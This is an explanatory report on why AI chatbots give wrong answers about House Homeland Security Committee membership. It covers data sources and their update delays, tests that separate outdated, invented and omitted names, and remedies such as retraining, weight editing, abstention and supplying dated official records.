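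Congress.gov added a simpler feature for the Senate in February 2026. Committee pages now have a "members" tab and senators' pages have a "committees" tab, according to the Library of Congress' *Congress.gov New, Tip, and Top* (2026). Both tabs cover only the current Congress.

Many programmers instead use congress-legislators, a free dataset that volunteers maintain from official House, Senate and Library of Congress data, according to *Legislators and Committees*. 5calls' *congress-legislators*, a copy of the project's page, lists members of Congress since 1789 but only current committee membership. The current file therefore can't show who sat on the Homeland Security committee in June 2025.

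### How quickly does each source record a change?

None of these sources appears to publish figures on how long a committee change takes to reach it. A few dates and procedures give a rough idea:

- **The Clerk's lists.** The official list of 16 September 2025 no longer showed Clay Higgins on Homeland Security. He had left in August, so this update took less than seven weeks and possibly much less.
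- **congress-legislators.** Its speed depends on when a volunteer notices a change. A log at Ecosyste.ms shows that in 2024 one volunteer proposed removing Senator Menendez and adding his replacement, George Helmy, while another proposed adding Helmy's committee seats. A program could have read the file between the two changes and found the new senator with no committees.
- **Willis's record.** A daily check can catch a change within a day, but only after the House has published the resolution or letter. Unclear names also have to wait for Willis.
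- **The Congress.gov API.** It carried the July postponement, but neither Harris nor Schuman gives the time at which the change appeared there.

Daily updates would be enough for most questions about a committee, since the Homeland Security Committee's membership changed on only about a dozen dates between January 2025 and April 2026. Hearing schedules need more frequent updates, because the House can cancel a hearing the evening before.

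### Connecting a model to the data

A developer can give a model direct access to a database so that it doesn't have to search the web. The model chooses from a set of functions, each of which sends a fixed kind of request and returns the result. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (Loffredo and Yun, 2025) describes CongressRA, a system of this kind built for scholars of Congress. It can search the web, call the Congress.gov API, query stored tables and search bill summaries and news articles by meaning.

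Researchers demonstrated the CongressRA system by estimating legislative gridlock, the share of prominent policy issues on which Congress passes no law. For the Congress of 2019–2020, the system found ten issues in New York Times articles, searched for related bills and checked which had become law. Six of the ten issues had at least one law, which gave a gridlock score of 0.40. The researchers still had to review the bills by hand because the system did not always filter out unrelated ones.

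CongressRA found patterns similar to those found by three commercial AI research tools. Its main advantage was that it listed all the articles and bills behind its answer, so researchers could check them. The comparison did not test whether direct access makes answers about officeholders more accurate.

The design is also weaker on committee questions. Loffredo and Yun used the API for bills and members because stored files can go out of date, but they kept committee assignments in a stored table, using data collected by Charles Stewart and Jonathan Woon. According to Willis, Stewart's data run only to the 114th Congress, which ended in January 2017. Unless someone had extended the table, CongressRA could not have used it to answer a question about the current Homeland Security Committee.

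Congress's own offices have begun to build such connections. First Branch Forecast reports that in late 2025 the Government Publishing Office announced a server that gives AI tools direct access to its official documents. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside data. But official information is still scattered. In written testimony for the postponed hearing, the American Governance Institute (2026) complained of inconsistent formats and "haphazard timelines", and asked Congress to fund full-time staff to coordinate its data.

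### Have the election partnerships helped?

AI companies have developed direct data connections most fully for election information. The nonprofit Democracy Works maintains a database of upcoming elections, voting locations, ballot information and identification rules. Democracy Works (2026) says its staff work with election officials to keep the data current. A chatbot can answer from the data, send the user to a trusted website or do both, according to Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026).

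A link to voting information leaves the chatbot's own answer unchanged. Anthropic's partnership with Democracy Works began in 2024 by sending users to another site (Democracy Works, 2024). In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) still described a banner linking to TurboVote, a Democracy Works site for voters. By late October, Anthropic had announced that it would bring official voting information into Claude's conversations. OpenAI announced its partnership in May and reported on 20 October that the data was live in ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, 2026). Google has a similar arrangement for its search engine and AI answers (Democracy Works, *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections*, 2026).

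None of the companies appears to have published a comparison of answers with and without the data. Anthropic tested how often Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of more than 600 prompts, and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. The test measured only whether a search took place, although Anthropic concludes that users consistently reach up-to-date information. A search can return an old page, or one like the Burke County page.

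The independent tests do not settle the question either. De la Fuente and colleagues collected their answers in June, before OpenAI's connection went live. Schaul and Duncan write that the partnerships "did not prevent significant errors", but they also did some of their testing before 20 October. Many of the errors they found concerned candidates and districts, whereas OpenAI says its connection covers registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements.

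Gardner (2026) summarizes the closest match, IFPG's October test of questions about how to vote, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The results show that errors remained, but not whether the partnerships had reduced them. Part of the test used developer interfaces, which may not include the Democracy Works data.

Even a successful partnership of this kind would not help with committee rosters, because Democracy Works covers elections, not what members do in office. A developer could instead connect a chatbot to Willis's record or the Clerk's files, but no major AI company appears to have announced doing so for committee membership.

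## How can one find out why an answer was wrong, and what repairs it?

Suppose that on 1 May 2026 someone asks a chatbot with a search tool who sits on the House Committee on Homeland Security. Its model has a training cutoff of October 2025. The chatbot lists 36 names, including 32 of the 33 actual members. Five entries are faulty, if a missing name counts as one:

- Mark Green, named as chair
- Marjorie Taylor Greene
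- Robert Garcia
- Thomas Hale of Ohio
- Al Green, who is missing

These errors could have five different causes, and what repairs one may do nothing for another.

### Seven tests

Someone who cannot inspect the model's weights can still narrow down the cause by asking the question again and changing one thing at a time. Each attempt needs a new conversation, because models tend to reuse their earlier answers.

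| Test | Result | What it suggests | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look the name up in dated records | It was true once, or never | An outdated answer, or a fabrication | Why the model gave it |
| Ask with search off | The error disappears | A page, or the model's reading of it, caused the error | That the model's memory is right about other names |
| Add a date cue | The current name appears | The model has stored both names and favours the older one | That the model isn't just guessing that someone new took over |
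| Ask in the other direction | The right answer appears | A recall failure | If the model fails, that the fact is missing |
| Offer the right name in multiple choice | The model picks it | The fact is stored but hard to produce | That luck or elimination played no part |
| Repeat the question about ten times | The answers differ | A guess | If the answers agree, that they are true |
| Paste in the official list | The error disappears | A better source would repair the answer | What the model had stored |

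Dated records show why the list was wrong. Three of the names are outdated, because Garcia left the committee in June 2025, Mark Green in July 2025 and Greene in January 2026. Hale doesn't exist, so that entry is a fabrication. Al Green joined in May 2025 and is still a member, so his absence from the list is an omission.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, automated this step for posts such as head of government and head coach by comparing models' wrong answers with dated lists of holders from Wikidata. When a model named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the list showed that he had once held the job. Other answers matched nobody on the list. The researchers warn that such an answer may not be invented, because the list may have gaps or use another form of the name.

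**With search off**, Garcia disappears from the answer, and the other four errors remain. His name probably came from an old page, such as the spring 2025 copy of the committee's page, which lists him. Vince Fong and others who joined after the training cutoff also disappear, because search had supplied their names.

Another test is to add a date to the question. Asked who chairs the committee "as of 1 May 2026", the model answers Garbarino, so it probably learned both names. It still includes Greene in the list when given the date. She left after the training cutoff, so the model probably never learned that she had left. A date can also lead a model to change answers that were right, so a control question is useful. Bennie Thompson has been the senior Democrat throughout, and the model should still name him when the question includes the date.

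Asking a question in reverse can show whether the model stored a fact it failed to produce. When asked which committees Al Green sits on, the model includes Homeland Security, so it had stored his seat even though it left him out when listing the committee's members. If it had failed the reverse question too, the next step would be a multiple-choice question offering his name with three others. One right answer is weak evidence, since guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. Calderon and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question eight times, placing the right answer in each of the four positions twice. Guessing would get all eight right about once in 65,000 trials.

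When the model is asked the same question ten times, it names several invented people for the seat that went to Hale, which suggests it is guessing. It names Mark Green as chair every time.

All five errors disappear when the current official roster is pasted into the prompt. If one had remained, the model would have either misread the roster or answered from memory instead.

Most of these tests also change the wording of the question, and new wording alone can change an answer. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that two small models had answered wrongly and asked them again with other wordings, instructions and settings that added no information. For 62% of the questions, at least one variation produced the right answer. A date cue that works once may therefore have worked only because it changed the question's wording. A better test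 would first try about ten neutral rewordings, then check whether the date cue does better. In this study, results from ten variations agreed well with those from 30.

One right answer among many attempts is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact. For the typical question in the 62%, only 13–17% of the rewordings produced the right answer, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. Where no rewording worked, the model may still have stored the fact, because an untried wording might have worked.

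### Measuring disagreement

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned repetition into a score. Their program asks a model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in the answers. It then groups answers that mean the same thing, which it tests by checking whether each implies the other. "Garbarino" and "The chair is Andrew Garbarino of New York" therefore go in one group. If p is the share of answers in a group, the score is

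semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The score is zero when every answer means the same thing, and rises as the answers spread over more groups.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Garbarino as chair, ten times | 0 |
| Mark Green as chair, ten times | 0 |
| Four invented members from Ohio, named 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.85 |
| Ten different invented members | 3.32 |

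The first two rows show why the method misses outdated answers. A model that learned "Mark Green" from years of text repeats it as consistently as it would a correct name. Farquhar and colleagues say the method does not suit consistent errors learned from training data.

Semantic entropy did predict wrong answers in general, with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks (0.5 is chance). A version that compared exact wording instead of meaning scored 0.69.

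A roster needs an extra step because two complete lists can differ in order and length as well as content. Farquhar and colleagues, who faced this problem with biographies, used a program to split each biography into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then asked the model those questions. For a roster, that could mean a separate set of questions about each name.

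Elbadry and colleagues tested whether semantic entropy could identify facts that had changed since a model's cutoff. Its average AUROC across six models was 0.54, barely better than chance. The test is harsh because the method's inventors didn't intend it to detect change. The study also included answers that named someone who had left the post in question before the cutoff. In 31% of these, the model was less uncertain than in its typical correct answer.

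A classifier that read the models' internal numbers did much better, with an AUROC of 0.80–0.93, so the models contained some information about which facts had changed that their answers did not show. Running the classifier requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. A simpler method used only how often a post's holder had changed before the cutoff, and reached an AUROC of 0.71 on the facts that had changed at least once. Developers can use these methods to decide which answers to look up. When the researchers simulated checking only a fifth of the answers, choosing them with the classifier caught 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% using the rate of past changes and 45% using the model's uncertainty about its first word.

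Asking a question repeatedly also misses some fabrications. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, asked Llama-3-8B each question ten times. In about 12% of the cases where it was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. They then trained models to vary their answers more, which usually made errors easier to detect. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but ordinary fine-tuning had already raised it to 0.80.

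An invented name may also be harder to catch when it follows another invented name. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that came straight after another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The study used small models and long prose answers, so it is only weak evidence about lists.

### Getting an easy question right every time

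A chatbot that gives the right roster once may still fail on the next attempt. Google DeepMind released a benchmark for this kind of unreliability in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

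Each model answers every question six times. The main score estimates the chance that 16 answers, four to each of a family's four questions, would all be right. One wrong answer out of 24 lowers a model's score for that family from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to that question avoid the wrong one.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
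|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Averaged over the 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors were nearly all of the first kind. It got 2.2% of questions wrong on a single try, and trying four times reduced this only to 2.1%. If other strong models become this consistent, repeating a question will reveal fewer of their errors.

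The scores don't measure how often these models would answer a question about a committee incorrectly. The models had no search tool, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. Only three of the 136 families test whether a model detects that something never happened or doesn't exist, which is the closest the exam comes to the Thomas Hale case. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the models would fail less often on everyday questions. On the original questions, 90.8% of people's single attempts were correct.

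The scoring method would suit a roster, though. A tester could word the question four ways, ask each version several times, and count a roster as correct only if every answer was right. Ten correct answers in a row don't prove that a chatbot is reliable, since one that is wrong 20% of the time will still get ten in a row right about one time in nine.

### Adding or editing facts

Greene's departure came after the model's cutoff, so the model needs new information, which a developer can supply by continuing to train it on newer text. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, offer indirect evidence that this works. They asked 12 models about medical advice that authorities had reversed. All 12 did nearly perfectly on reversals from years before their training. On recent ones, GPT-4o got 76% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 87%. The gap between older and recent reversals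 was statistically significant for ten of the 12 models, though the recent questions may have been harder.

Further training on newer text doesn't delete the older fact, so it can turn a missing fact into a conflict between two stored ones. Hossain and colleagues point out that retrieval, weight editing and continued training all treat an outdated answer as a sign of missing information, even though the model may already have the newer name.

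Weight editing replaces one fact by calculating a small change to the model's weights, for instance to make Garbarino the chair instead of Green, without retraining the whole model. Elbadry and colleagues note that someone must first find out which facts are outdated. By then they have the right answer and could give it to the model directly. They would also need to test the edit with both direct and reverse questions. The Homeland Security Committee alone had 16 arrivals and departures between its first full roster in January 2025 and late April 2026, and each would have needed an edit.

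Training a model on new facts can also make it get old ones wrong. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, some containing facts it didn't already have. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it did, it made more mistakes about facts it already had. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that a newly learned fact can also turn up in answers to unrelated questions. They reduced this by at least half by rewriting the training text or by discarding the largest changes to the weights.

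### Reaching facts the model already has

The errors about Mark Green and Al Green are easier to fix, because the model has stored the right answers. Adding a date to the question can be enough to fix the Mark Green error. Thinking is the better remedy for the Al Green error, because it often recovers facts that a model has stored but doesn't produce.

Thinking also makes some models' answers more consistent. On the DeepMind exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 35% of families right all 16 times at its lowest thinking setting and 68% at its highest. Gemini 4 Neon gained nothing from more thinking.

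In a broader test of matching remedies to causes, Kim and colleagues evaluated seven methods that use a model's uncertainty to find errors. Of the errors they flagged, these methods corrected about 30% of those that rewording could fix, but only 4% of those that no rewording had fixed. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of that second group, which is still low, perhaps because the added text often lacked the missing fact.

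### Rewarding a model for abstaining

The model needs to learn to omit a name when it has no basis for one. More facts would not stop it from inventing Hale, but scoring rules that penalize wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose, would train it to leave the name out. An instruction can have a similar effect. When Kim and colleagues added "If uncertain, say: I don't know" to the instructions they tried, the share of wrong answers that stayed wrong and confident under every variation fell from 36% to 4%. The effect on a single conversation would be smaller, because the researchers counted a model as uncertain if it expressed doubt in even one variation.

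Abstaining also removes correct answers. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to each of 20 names on a roster, and these probabilities are accurate. If it lists all of them, 12 are right and 8 are wrong. If it is trained to list only names with a probability of at least 75%, it omits all 20, including the 12 correct ones. A developer can reduce this loss only by making the model better at distinguishing correct names from incorrect ones.

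Abstention training is also unlikely to remove Mark Green from the list, because the model shows no uncertainty about him. The errors that remain can be harder to detect. The uncertainty-based methods missed half of the few wrong answers that stayed confident under every variation, even with permission to say "I don't know".

### Giving the model the record

The answer "Garcia" came from an old page, so the remedy is to use a current page. This is also the most general remedy for facts that change, because a current list would have corrected all five entries, whatever caused the errors.

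Ahmed and colleagues tested how models respond to current and outdated documents, using 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. Four open models followed a current document in 97–100% of trials, but they often followed outdated ones too. Among questions each model had answered correctly without a document, a single outdated document made Llama wrong on 30% and Qwen on 37%. Those figures rose to 66% and 75% when the models were instructed to follow the document. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a similar test.

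Putting dates on the document and the question helped only a little. Models were shown the same old document twice, once with a date when its advice still applied and once with a later date, but they rarely changed their answers enough. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the prompt gave this information in a sentence and in all 50 when it used a small table. Smaller models improved less.

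A committee record with entries such as "Robert Garcia, left 27 June 2025" is therefore better than a page that only has a date at the top.

Developers can also have the search system rank newer documents higher. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, this reduced the share of answers that outdated documents changed from right to wrong. The reduction was 5 to 10 percentage points, provided the dates were accurate. An old roster that a website has stamped with today's date would still be ranked as new.
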